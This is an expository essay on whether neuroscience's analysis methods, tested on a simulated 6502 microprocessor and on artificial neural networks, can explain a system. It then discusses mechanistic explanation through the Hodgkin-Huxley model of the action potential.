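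Chirimuuta sees the main benefit of the analogy as letting scientists separate the features of a brain that process information from those that only keep the tissue alive. This is easy on a chip, because the designers know that the power supply keeps the adders running and is not part of the computation. In a brain, the separation is a hypothesis that can be wrong. For example, CCR5 is an immune receptor, and under normal conditions most of its messenger RNA in the hippocampus is in microglia, the brain's immune cells, rather than in neurons. Someone using the analogy to sort the brain's molecules would probably have classed CCR5 as maintenance, but it helps determine which memories a mouse connects.

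## What did the methods of neuroscience find in a microprocessor?

The idea of testing biologists' methods on a man-made machine is older than Jonas and Kording's study. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) credits his high school mathematics teacher, who recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet they seemed to understand it less as facts accumulated. To see whether their way of working was at fault, he imagined them trying to repair a broken transistor radio.

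His biologists know only that a radio should play music. They collect many identical working radios, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and then remove them one at a time. One researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music, and the long metal rod at its end becomes known as the Most Important Component. A rival shows that some radios need a graphite object instead of the rod, even though they look the same as radios that need the rod. Eventually someone discovers a switch that determines which part a radio needs. These findings are all true, but they don't explain what an antenna does.

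Lazebnik thought that such biologists might repair the radio if a component had visibly burnt out. They would probably fail if several components were out of tune, because they could not detect this from how the components looked or were connected. An engineer could repair the radio in either case, because electronics has a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the electrical values of the components rather than their colours, and engineers can recognise an amplifier in the diagram of a device they have never seen. Lazebnik wanted biologists to use a similar language instead of diagrams with arrows running everywhere.

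*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) replaces the radio with a computer and imagines different kinds of neuroscientist studying it. One measures voltages across the circuit board and finds a lot of activity around the processor during heavy computation. Others build a heat-detecting camera and discover that opening a file involves a network of processor, memory, disk controller and disk. Another puts an electrode into the processor and finds a spot that responds to certain numbers. He concludes that the area represents numbers, but the spot is active whenever one particular binary digit is 1. The last collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with a faulty picture all have damage to the video card.

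Some of this is useful. For example, the heat camera can diagnose a broken disk controller. But Brown pointed out that nobody in the story could build a computer from what they had learned. He wanted neuroscientists to share a theory of how the brain's elements combine into working units, as engineers share circuit theory. He denied that the story was meant to show that the brain is a computer.

Lazebnik and Brown decided for themselves what their researchers would find. Jonas and Kording did the experiments.

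### The chip as a laboratory animal

In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the problem that led to the study. Neuroscientists were planning to record from a million neurons at once, but they could not test whether their methods of analysis would work on such recordings until they had them. Without testing the methods, they could not tell whether the recordings would be worth having. With a simulated chip, they could get complete recordings immediately and test the methods on them.

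The simulation came from the Visual6502 project. Its members dissolved the packaging of several 6502 chips in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 tiles. Using software and extensive hand labelling, they traced the wiring and produced a *netlist*, a complete list of the transistors and their connections. Besides the 3,510 switches, the chip has another 1,018 transistors that pull wires towards the high voltage. The photographs did not show these, so the team inferred them from the layout of the circuits.

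Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated 10 seconds of each, which gave over 250 frames per game, and dropped a fourth game, Asteroids, because it did not reliably produce a picture. The chip started each game and ran it without a player, because the simulator was far too slow for anyone to play and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware for the joystick.

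### Wiring and lesions

The first analysis used only the netlist. Jonas and Kording had earlier developed an algorithm that sorts cells into types by whether they have similar connections over similar distances. They applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. One of the groups it produced consists of transistors that hold a digit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. (The clock is a signal that switches regularly between low and high to keep the circuits in step.) Two other groups mostly turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group controls whether the registers take in data from a set of shared wires or put data onto it.

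These groups correspond to real functions, so the algorithm recovered something one level above the individual transistor. But they aren't cell types, since the chip has only one type of transistor and the groups differ only in how their members are connected. They also don't show how an instruction uses the registers. Jonas and Kording needed the netlist to simulate the chip at all, so they did not conclude that wiring diagrams are useless.

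For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started a game, and checked whether the chip drew the first frame. They did this for every transistor with every game.

| Games that the lesion stopped | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.

The 186 transistors in the third row belong to adders and other circuits that any program can use, so none is specialised for one game. But a neuroscientist who found neurons that an animal needs for one behaviour and not for two others might say that they are specialised for it. Jonas and Kording joke about this inference, suggesting that there may be a Donkey Kong transistor.

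A NAND gate shows how the illusion can arise. If one of its two transistors is stuck on, the output goes low whenever the other input is high, instead of only when both inputs are high. The damaged gate is therefore wrong for only one of the four possible input combinations. A game will fail only if that combination occurs before the first frame and the error affects what follows. One game can therefore fail while another that uses the same gate still runs, because the two process different numbers.

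The 1,565 transistors in the last row are just as easy to misread, because a transistor that serves only subtraction will appear to do nothing if no game subtracts anything before its first frame. The results depend on the three games and on how long each one runs, and Jonas and Kording did not expect the results to carry over to other games.

### Tuning curves and correlations

Next, Jonas and Kording looked at the chip's activity, counting each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. The records look much like recordings from neurons. A *tuning curve* is a graph of how strongly a unit responds to each value of a stimulus or signal. To make one for each transistor, they added up its spikes over 100 time steps and plotted the total against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They used Space Invaders, which had the most even spread of brightness of the games, although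 each game has only a few colours.

A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some responded most at one level of brightness, and others had more complicated tuning curves. The researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they show is directly related to brightness. They suspected that the curves reflect different stages of the game. If a program does one kind of work while the screen is dark and another while it is bright, every transistor used for the first kind will appear to be tuned to dark pixels.

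In the fourth analysis, Jonas and Kording studied how transistors behave together. They randomly picked 64 transistors with close to average activity and recorded which of them spiked together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs had little or no correlation, which suggests that each transistor acts independently. The researchers then scrambled the recordings to see how many transistors would spike together if they did act independently, and the results were very different from the real recordings.

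An XOR gate shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose two wires carry random digits and a third carries their exclusive or. Any two of the three wires look unrelated, since knowing one digit doesn't help in guessing another. But the number of high wires is always zero or two. If all three wires were independent, one or three would be high half the time.

Neuroscientists had found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in recordings from neurons, and had hoped it would reveal how neurons interact. The chip produces very similar statistics with simple switches. These statistics correctly show that the transistors are not independent, but they are of little help in identifying the chip's circuit, because many different circuits would produce the same result.

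### Averages, influences and components

Researchers often record from regions of a brain because they can't record from every cell. An electrode can pick up the *local field potential*, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many nearby cells, and brain scanners take even coarser measurements. Jonas and Kording imitated such recordings by averaging the switching of transistors over small areas of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong.

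The averages look like brain signals, and each region has its own rhythms. The strength of the signal also falls off with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some neuroscientists read this pattern as a sign that the brain keeps itself at a tipping point between quiet and runaway activity, but the chip does nothing of the kind. Its rhythms are by-products of the computation, and we can learn little from their frequencies about how information flows. Even Jonas and Kording, who know the chip well, had expected much sharper peaks.

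They then used the regional averages to investigate which regions influence which others. One signal *Granger-causes* another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. They compared five regions: two parts of the decoder, the registers, the accumulator, and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero.

| Result of the analysis | What happens in the chip |
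|---|---|
| The decoder influences the registers and the status bits | It does |
| The registers influence the accumulator | They do |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate in Donkey Kong | They work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers in Pitfall | It does |

This method did better than the tuning curves. Someone who knew nothing about the chip would learn from it that the decoder is in some sense upstream of the registers. But the same calculation produces both the correct arrows and the wrong ones, and nobody could tell them apart without the chip's design. Even if every arrow between the five regions were correct, the arrows would not show that the decoder interprets instructions.

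The last analysis was the only one to use the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording looked for six signals that could be mixed in different proportions to approximate the activity of every transistor. The method, called non-negative matrix factorisation, allows signals to be added but not subtracted. They chose six because that number gave the results easiest to interpret, and compared each of the six with 25 signals of known purpose in the chip.

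Three notable components followed, respectively, the clock, a second clock signal that is high when the first is low, and the line that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The algorithm found these real features of the chip without being told to look for them. However, the researchers could name the components only because they had the list of 25 signals. The components also don't show what the chip does with the data it reads.

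Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons for this. Their recordings covered only the start of a few games, so they missed much of what the chip can do. A weighted sum of signals also can't capture many relations between transistors. For example, no weighted sum of two binary digits equals their exclusive or. Finally, the method does not look for parts within parts.

Kording discussed possible remedies in a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* Lesions might work if experimenters could switch parts on and off during chosen instructions. Tuning curves might work if they ran many programs and related the activity to instructions instead of pixels. He wrote "No idea!" on his slide about how to make correlations, regional averages and Granger causality work.

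### Is the chip a fair test?

The results divided neuroscientists before they were published. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Jonas recalls that when he presented them at a workshop, some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier but never got round to it. Others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the study's point was one that most thoughtful people already believed but had not said out loud.

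Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". He cited the brain's variability, spare circuits, constant rewiring and evolutionary origin, and saw no reason to expect methods suited to one to work on the other.

Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from processors to brains requires care, but they note that brains have prominent rhythms that may act as clocks. Their main reply is that a method that fails on a processor can't be trusted on a brain, which is harder to understand.

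This argument depends on the assumption that the chip is the easier case. The assumption seems right for lesions, because losing an important brain region may have no visible effect if another region takes over. It is less clear for Granger causality. If a signal's own past predicts it perfectly, no other signal can improve the prediction, and the method will miss a real influence. A chip with a clock produces many signals like this, so the randomness of neurons may make influences easier to detect in a brain.

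Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves are arguably more justified for brains, because brain areas are more strongly modular. But they warn that this could be an illusion, since researchers who have looked closely at single areas have found cells that respond in many different ways.

Lesions may also affect brains differently from microprocessors. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes how Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded from nearly all the neurons of young zebrafish. Moving stripes beneath the fish made them swim as if to hold their place in a stream. The researchers then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity correlated with swimming. Some of these lesions weakened the fish's swimming, as expected, but destroying cells in one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Benster concludes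 that lesions in brains tend to modify behaviour, whereas those in computers either crash the program or do nothing.

Some of this contrast arises because Jonas and Kording scored their lesions only by whether a first frame appeared. If they had compared the frames pixel by pixel, they might also have found subtler effects.

Benster also points to a method they did not try, which is to stimulate small groups of parts and see what happens. On a chip, one could start with a single transistor, then move to gates and larger circuits. An experimenter who could set the three inputs of a one-bit adder would need only eight trials to get its complete table of outputs. This is a serious alternative, but it depends on knowing which transistors to group together and which wires are the inputs. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain can be summarised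 as modules within modules at all.

### Games, theories and behaviour

Playing a video game is a poor experimental task because it uses so many of the chip's abilities at once. Jonas and Kording accept this, and say that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. But they argue that neuroscientists face the same problem, since even a simple laboratory task requires an animal to see, pay attention, remember and move.

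That defence is only partly convincing. Experimenters who can't isolate an ability can often compare two tasks, only one of which requires it. On the chip, they could run a program that adds two numbers and an otherwise identical one that computes their logical "and". A transistor that only the first program needs would be a good candidate for part of the carrying circuit. Jonas and Kording compared three games that differ in many ways, so their lesions could not have identified anything so specific.

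To make a comparison like this, an experimenter has to suspect that the chip adds. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had any. In *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, a paper about tinnitus (the perception of a sound that isn't there), Krauss and Schilling (2020) say that a theory that the chip does arithmetic would have led to the hypothesis that it contains one-bit adders. But they doubt that testing one verbal hypothesis after another is enough, and want researchers to build models that perform the task and compare them with the brain.

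The study is evidence against the hope that large datasets and general-purpose algorithms will produce a good theory by themselves, which is the hope Jonas and Kording set out to challenge. Jonas told Science News that the results should warn people against collecting big datasets without theories that can guide experiments and be refuted by them. The study does not show that neuroscientists who have a good theory would fail.

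Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, agrees that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what, and proposes deriving one for the brain from differences in cell layers between areas of the cortex. The chip results offer little support for this approach, since sorting the chip's parts by their connections produced groups with real functions but did not explain the computation. Seol also acknowledges that a boundary between areas does not reveal an algorithm.

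In a 2017 paper, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, the neurologist John Krakauer and his colleagues argued for starting from behaviour instead. Krakauer explains in an interview with the podcaster Jim Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that one has to break a behaviour into its components before looking for their basis in the nervous system. When an animal runs, its legs move, but it also breathes harder and its heart beats faster. A researcher who records from the spinal cord without first separating these components may find activity that goes with any of them.

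Charles Sherrington's experiments on cats show what such a breakdown can achieve. A cat whose spinal cord has been cut off from its brain can still walk and trot on a treadmill with its hind legs, so the spinal cord can produce the rhythm of walking without the brain. Keeping balance, crossing uneven ground and deciding when to switch from a walk to a run are further components, and explaining them requires studying higher parts of the nervous system.

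Krakauer and colleagues also criticise what they call "filler verbs". A researcher finds that a neuron's activity correlates with a behaviour, and writes that the neuron "underlies" the behaviour or is "involved" in it. These verbs sound more explanatory than "correlates with" but add no evidence. In the chip study, for example, writing that 186 transistors are involved in particular games, or that a transistor regulates brightness, would mislead readers.

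Breaking down the behaviour would have helped Jonas and Kording. To run Donkey Kong, a machine has to keep track of positions, change them by small amounts and detect when two objects touch. A researcher who listed these requirements would expect to find memory, addition and comparison in the machine. But they could not tell from the list that the chip fetches instructions one at a time from a stored program, since a machine built only to play Donkey Kong would have to meet the same requirements. Behaviour is a good guide to what the parts must achieve together, but researchers have to look inside the machine to find out how the parts are organised.

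### Later tests on the same chip

Jonas and Kording hoped that others would use the chip to test new methods. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists data from the chip among the datasets for testing algorithms that try to infer causes from recordings. The data come from *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), in which Wang and Kording returned to the simulated chip to find out which transistors affect which others.

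The netlist shows that two transistors are connected but not which one affects the other. So the researchers changed the state of one transistor at a time and watched the rest for half a clock cycle. If another transistor behaved differently than in an undisturbed run, they counted the first as a cause of the second. To avoid duplicates, they left out transistors that behaved identically to others. In the first stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal.

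The effects of disturbing a transistor also changed from moment to moment. Disturbing transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip at one point in the game, because it can influence a wire that leads to the clock circuits, but affected few transistors at two earlier points. Transistor 134 had no effect on any other transistor when it was tested, even though it is connected to others. A complete wiring diagram shows which parts could affect each other but not which ones do at a given time.

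Wang and Kording used these answers to test several methods that rely only on the undisturbed recordings. They also trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on pairs of recordings labeled with the right answers. The training pairs came from one half of the chip during Donkey Kong, and the test pairs came from the other half at different times. Each method ranked the pairs by how likely they were to be causal. A score of 1 means that all the causal pairs came first, and a random ranking would score around 0.01 in the first stretch of the game.

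| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Granger causality does better than chance but no better than plain correlation on Donkey Kong, and only slightly better than correlation on the other games. All the methods score highly on another common measure, the chance that a method ranks a causal pair above a non-causal one. On Donkey Kong, correlation scores 0.87 and the trained network 0.97. But causal pairs are so rare that a method with a high score can still produce many false alarms. A method that found all 300 causal pairs and wrongly flagged just 5% of the others would produce about 1,800 false alarms, and only one in seven of the pairs it flagged would be causal.

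The trained network is a clear improvement, including on two games it was not trained on. Wang and Kording also trained and tested the approach on simulated brain scans. It scored 0.97 on one simulated network, where correlation scored 0.47, but it did poorly on networks that behaved very differently from its training examples. To use it on a real brain, researchers would therefore first need to establish by experiment the influence between neurons in many pairs from the same kind of brain. The method would then give them a longer list of which cells affect which, but they would still have to work out what the cells compute.

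### The question of the right answer

All seven analyses are judged against the designers' account of the chip. This standard could be unfair to a method that reveals something true and useful that the designers left out of their diagrams. It is fair to the false results. The idea of "Donkey Kong transistors" would mislead anyone trying to predict what a new game needs, so it is not an alternative way of understanding the chip. The standard is less fair to results that are true but limited, such as finding the clock.

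van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, offers a kinder way to judge these. In what he calls the premechanism stage, researchers narrow down where and when in the brain a mechanism operates. In the mechanism stage, they establish how organised interactions between parts produce the computation. By this standard, the read-write signal is a respectable result of the first stage, and nobody should expect it to do the work of the second. Jonas and Kording would probably not disagree, as they call knowing where a function is located only the first step towards understanding.

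Grace Lindsay argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) that knowing the answer beforehand poses a different danger. Researchers who already know how a system works may credit a method with an insight that they supplied themselves, and may come to favour methods that find the kind of simple mechanism they expect. She therefore proposes testing the methods on artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units. Each unit adds up signals from others with different weights, and training sets the weights. An experimenter can record and alter every unit, as on the chip, but usually no one knows how a trained network does its task. Lindsay and David Bau make the same case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

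When researchers don't know the right answer, they need another way to tell whether a method has succeeded. Lindsay suggests four grades of result. The lowest is for results that nobody can interpret, the second is for results that give some intuition but don't suggest an experiment, the third is for results that do suggest one, and the highest is for results that suggest an experiment whose outcome confirms them. For example, suppose that a network recognises handwritten digits in spotty pictures, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the spots. If the analysis is right, removing the patterns for the spots should make the network better at reading digits.

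Lindsay's grades highlight the lack of follow-up experiments in the chip study. Jonas and Kording ran each analysis once and judged the result, but scientists normally follow up what they find. Having found a component that matched the read-write line, an obvious next step would be to hold that line at "read" and see whether the chip can still store anything. The supposed tuning to brightness could be tested by changing the colours in the game and leaving the rest of the program alone, which would soon have shown that brightness was not what mattered. A second round of experiments might have ruled out some of the false results.

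Research on artificial networks has supported one of the study's warnings. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, Lindsay's team found units in a network that fired only when certain objects were in a picture. When the researchers traced the flow of information, they found that these units played no part in the network's ability to identify things. As with the transistors that seemed to prefer dark pixels, the units' strong and selective responses did not show what they were for.

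Lesions were more informative in an artificial neural network than on the chip. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained one network both to recognise 450 types of object and to identify the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units impaired only face recognition, and disabling others impaired only object recognition. Damage to an early layer, which handles basic shapes, impaired both equally. Dobs concluded that the network had developed separate parts for the two tasks because it had to do both well.

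Dobs and colleagues also trained a network to categorise food. It developed a separate part for this, which they did not expect because there was no evidence at the time that the human brain has one. Other teams have since found areas in the human brain that specialise in food. Dobs and colleagues used the same basic technique as Jonas and Kording, but they had chosen tasks that differ in a known way, and training had given their network parts that specialise in those tasks. The 6502 runs all its games on the same circuits, so searching for the parts that belong to one game was bound to mislead.

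## When does a model explain a phenomenon rather than summarise it?

Finding the parts that a task depends on, as Dobs and colleagues did in their networks, begins to explain how a system performs the task. Philosophers called the new mechanists have tried to state what else an explanation needs. In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to a finish. By entities they mean parts. At a synapse, for example, the set-up is the arrival of a spike at the end of a nerve fibre. Calcium then flows into the fibre and starts a chain of chemical reactions, and at the finish small sacs empty their contents into the gap between the cells.

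Nothing in Balmer's formula corresponds to an entity or an activity, so on this view it could not explain hydrogen's spectral lines, however well it fitted them. Other models are harder to judge, because a model can describe entities and activities and still fail to explain the phenomenon.

### Sketches, filler terms and guesses

Craver grades models of mechanisms on two scales. One runs from a *mechanism sketch*, which has gaps, to a complete model, which describes every part, activity and organisational feature that matters to the phenomenon. Hardly any model is complete, and scientists often leave out details that make no difference under the conditions they care about.

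A gap does little harm if a diagram marks it with an empty box or a question mark. Craver worries more about *filler terms*, words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which name what a part does without explaining how. Whether a filler term is a problem depends on whether its users could replace it with the details. A block diagram of the 6502 may have a box labelled "add", but a chip designer could replace the box with gates. Biologists can likewise list the steps by which DNA codes for proteins. But if a neuroscientist writes that the hippocampus encodes a memory and nobody can list the steps, "encodes" is only a placeholder for an explanation still to be found. Craver thinks people who forget this have an illusion of understanding.

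The other scale concerns whether the system really has the parts. A *how-possibly model* describes parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed, while a *how-actually model* describes the parts that do produce it. *How-plausibly models* lie in between and fit what researchers know so far. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people multiply in some other way. Similarly, a programmer can simulate part of the visual system in the programming language LISP without assuming that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations.

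A model can be complete without being correct, or the reverse. A complete diagram of an adder that calculates several carries at once is wrong for a chip that passes the carry from column to column. "The chip adds each column and passes on a carry" is correct for that chip but leaves out nearly everything about how it does this.

Craver cares about the difference between summaries and explanations because people who know a mechanism can work out how the phenomenon would change under new conditions, which the philosopher James Woodward calls answering what-if questions, and so can control it better. Craver illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to push from the side that avoided the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, making the trap harmless, they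 kept to the same rule. Craver infers that they had learned what works without learning why. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because pushing from either side works once the trap is harmless, so the chimpanzees had no reason to change their habit.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equation

Craver's main case is the spike, which neuroscientists also call the action potential. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of it in 1952, after years of experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre. The inside of a typical resting neuron is 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. During a spike, the voltage rises to about +35 mV because positively charged sodium ions flow in, then drops below its resting value because potassium ions, also positive, flow out.

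Hodgkin and Huxley treated a patch of the nerve's membrane as an electrical circuit. The total current through it, I, is the sum of four currents:

I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_l (V − V_l)

| Term | What it stands for | Value at rest (microamps per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| C_M dV/dt | Current that changes the charge stored on the two sides of the membrane | 0 |
| G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) | Potassium current | 4.4 outward |
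| G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) | Sodium current | 1.2 inward |
| G_l (V − V_l) | "Leakage", a small current of other ions | 3.2 inward |

V is the difference between the membrane's voltage and its resting value, and C_M is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms follow Ohm's law. Each multiplies a conductance, which measures how easily the ions cross, by a driving force. V_K, 12 mV below rest, is the value of V at which potassium would have no net tendency to flow in or out. The corresponding values for sodium and the leakage are V_Na, 115 mV above rest, and V_l, 10.6 mV above rest. At rest the inward and outward currents cancel, so the voltage stays constant.

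The maximum conductances G_K, G_Na and G_l are 36, 120 and 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm²). The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the maximum potassium and sodium conductances is available. At rest, n is about 0.32 and its fourth power is about 0.01, so the potassium conductance is about 0.4 mS/cm². If an experimenter raises the voltage by 27 mV and holds it there, n rises towards 0.70. The fourth power of 0.70 is 0.24, so the conductance rises towards 8.6 mS/cm². A little more than doubling n therefore increases the conductance more than twentyfold.

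A further equation gives the speed of the climb: dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β depend on the voltage. At 27 mV above rest, and at the temperature for which Hodgkin and Huxley stated their equations, α is 0.208 per millisecond and β is 0.089. The equation then gives these values:

| Milliseconds after the voltage changes | n | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
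| 1 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 7.7 |
| Much later | 0.70 | 8.6 |

The variable n changes fastest at the start, but the conductance depends on its fourth power and so rises slowly before speeding up. Hodgkin and Huxley had measured this delay and chose the power to match it. They said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but not by enough to justify the added complication.

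The two sodium variables, m and h, respond to voltage in opposite directions. When the voltage rises, m increases quickly, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further, which increases m again. This feedback produces the steep front of the spike. More slowly, h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and n rises, which lets potassium out.

Hodgkin and Huxley wanted to account for eight features of the spike, including its threshold, shape and speed, and the short period afterwards when the nerve is hard to excite. They had fitted the equations for n, m and h to measurements made while holding the voltage steady, not to travelling spikes. From these equations they calculated that a spike should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured 21.2.

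### Why Craver says that n, m and h do not explain

The Hodgkin and Huxley model seems to fit Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation, since the features of the spike follow partly from physical laws. Craver (2008), in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, calls it "an apparent dream case of covering-law explanation". Yet Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take the model's success as evidence that their equations were more than "an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the nerve's electrical behaviour equally well.

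Craver thinks Hodgkin and Huxley were right. They chose the expressions for n, m and h to fit curves, and used two variables for sodium instead of one because that made the fitting easier. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk has pointed out that tables of conductances could have replaced these expressions. Looking up the conductance at each moment would predict the same spike, so the success of the predictions can't show what n, m and h stand for in the membrane. The 4 in Balmer's formula likewise had no known physical meaning before Bohr.

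An equation also does not show which of its variables are causes. One can solve the total current equation for any variable, just as one can calculate a pendulum's length from its period. Hodgkin and Huxley's readers have to add the causal direction themselves.

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical meaning for the powers. Suppose potassium can cross at a point in the membrane only if four particles there are all in the right position. If each particle is in position with probability n, independently of the others, the probability that all four are in position is n⁴. For sodium, three activating particles must be in place and a blocking particle must be absent, which gives m³h. But they had no evidence that such particles existed, so this was a how-possibly model. Hodgkin later recalled that they had realised they could learn only very general facts about the molecules from electrical measurements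 alone, and had settled for the "more pedestrian aim" of finding simple equations.

Craver accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley partly explained the spike. They knew that the membrane's permeability changes, that ions then flow across it, and that this current changes the voltage. This is a mechanism sketch, with a gap where n, m and h appear in the equation, because nobody knew what changed the permeability.

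### What the discovery of ion channels added

In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to argue that ions cross the membrane through channels with gates that open and close. For several years, prominent scientists at meetings of the Biophysical Society insisted that "channel" was a filler term, and asked anyone who used it to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. In 1969 the biophysicist Kenneth Cole wrote to Hille that he might be pushing some of his channel arguments "pretty far".

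Craver proposes five tests for whether a part is real, and later research showed that sodium channels pass them all:

| Test | Sodium channels |
|---|---|
| The part has a stable set of properties | Biochemists have established their chemical sequence and how they respond to voltage |
| Independent techniques detect it | Researchers can purify them, record the current through a single one and see them with an electron microscope |
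| Scientists can use it to change other things | Manipulating them changes the membrane's voltage |
| It exists under the conditions in question | They are present in healthy neurons |
| It is relevant to the phenomenon | The poison tetrodotoxin blocks them and prevents spikes |

DNA and the membrane around the nucleus are real parts of a neuron, but Craver notes that they fail the last test because they are not relevant to the shape of a spike.

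Once researchers knew about the channels, they could answer questions the equations had left open. In the mechanism Craver describes, a ball of protein on a chain plugs the sodium channel after it opens, which is roughly what h tracks. Cutting the chain should therefore stop the channel from closing in this way. Somebody who had only the equations could represent this result by fixing h at 1, but could not have predicted that cutting anything would produce it. Researchers also measured a very small current as the channels open, which they explain by charged parts of the protein moving. This current seems to do nothing for the nerve's signalling, but a correct model of the channel has to account for it, so researchers can use it to rule out incorrect models.

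The power of 4 turned out to be partly right. The potassium channel has four subunits that change shape when it opens, although they do not cross the membrane as the imagined particles did. Craver considers the match a coincidence. Hodgkin and Huxley's remark about the fifth or sixth power supports this, since anyone who inferred the number of subunits from the best-fitting power might have arrived at five or six.

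Craver requires a full explanation to cover every aspect of the phenomenon, including by-products. By that standard, even the account in terms of channels may be incomplete. Drukarch and Wilhelmus (2025) write that researchers have reported mechanical, thermal and optical changes that accompany a spike and largely reverse. The standard electrical theory does not account for these changes. Whether this is a gap in the explanation depends on whether the changes count as part of the spike.

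### Levy's defence of Hodgkin and Huxley

Craver's reading has met strong opposition. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?* (2014), agrees that the model does not explain how a rise in voltage changes the membrane's conductance. But he thinks it does explain how a great many small events in the membrane add up to a spike.

Levy attributes a bare picture of these events to Hodgkin and Huxley, and calls it *discrete gating*. The membrane has many gates, each either open or closed to one kind of ion. The voltage affects the chance that a gate is open, and each gate acts independently of the others. On this picture, n⁴ is the proportion of potassium gates that are open. When n is 0.70, each potassium gate has a 24% chance of being open. Out of 100 gates, about 24 would be open at any moment, typically give or take 4. Out of a million, about 240,000 would be open, give or take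 about 430, which is less than 0.2% of the number open. So gates that open and close at random can together produce a smooth and predictable current, whatever the gates are made of.

Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence that ions cross the nerve membrane through gates. They ruled out the rival idea that special molecules carry the ions across, because this would have left an electrical trace that they did not find. Warming the nerve also made its conductance change faster but did not alter its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up the gates without adding any. In 1980 Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher reported recordings from single sodium channels, in which the current jumps up and down in steps. Without knowing the channel's structure, they added up several hundred of these recordings and got a smooth curve like the current through a whole cell.

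Levy therefore distinguishes a sketch from an abstraction. The makers of a sketch leave gaps because they lack information that would improve it, whereas the makers of an abstraction leave out details they consider irrelevant to their question. He also points out that, in the sentence after the warning Craver relies on, Hodgkin and Huxley call simple permeability changes "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that their equations had fitted. Later researchers kept their framework and changed the currents. In 1971, for example, John Connor and Charles Stevens added a second potassium current to model the neurons of gastropods (the group that includes snails and slugs). With this current, the model's firing rate no longer jumps suddenly at the threshold.

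Levy has the better case about how currents produce a spike. But Hodgkin and Huxley's list of eight features includes the changes in the membrane's resistance during a spike, and their equations describe the timing of these changes without explaining it. Levy also acknowledges that Hodgkin and Huxley never explicitly stated the discrete gating picture. That picture was at best a how-plausibly model in 1952, and the recordings that confirmed it came nearly three decades later.

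### Are the equations already a causal explanation?

Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is causal, and that philosophers who deny this have misread the original work. The experiments give good reasons to agree. Hodgkin and Huxley set the voltage themselves and measured what followed, so voltage and conductance are not merely correlated, as a barometer reading and a storm are. When they replaced the sodium in the fluid around the nerve, the early inward current disappeared. The terms of the equation correspond to currents that experimenters can alter separately. Tetrodotoxin, for instance, blocks the sodium current but not the potassium current.

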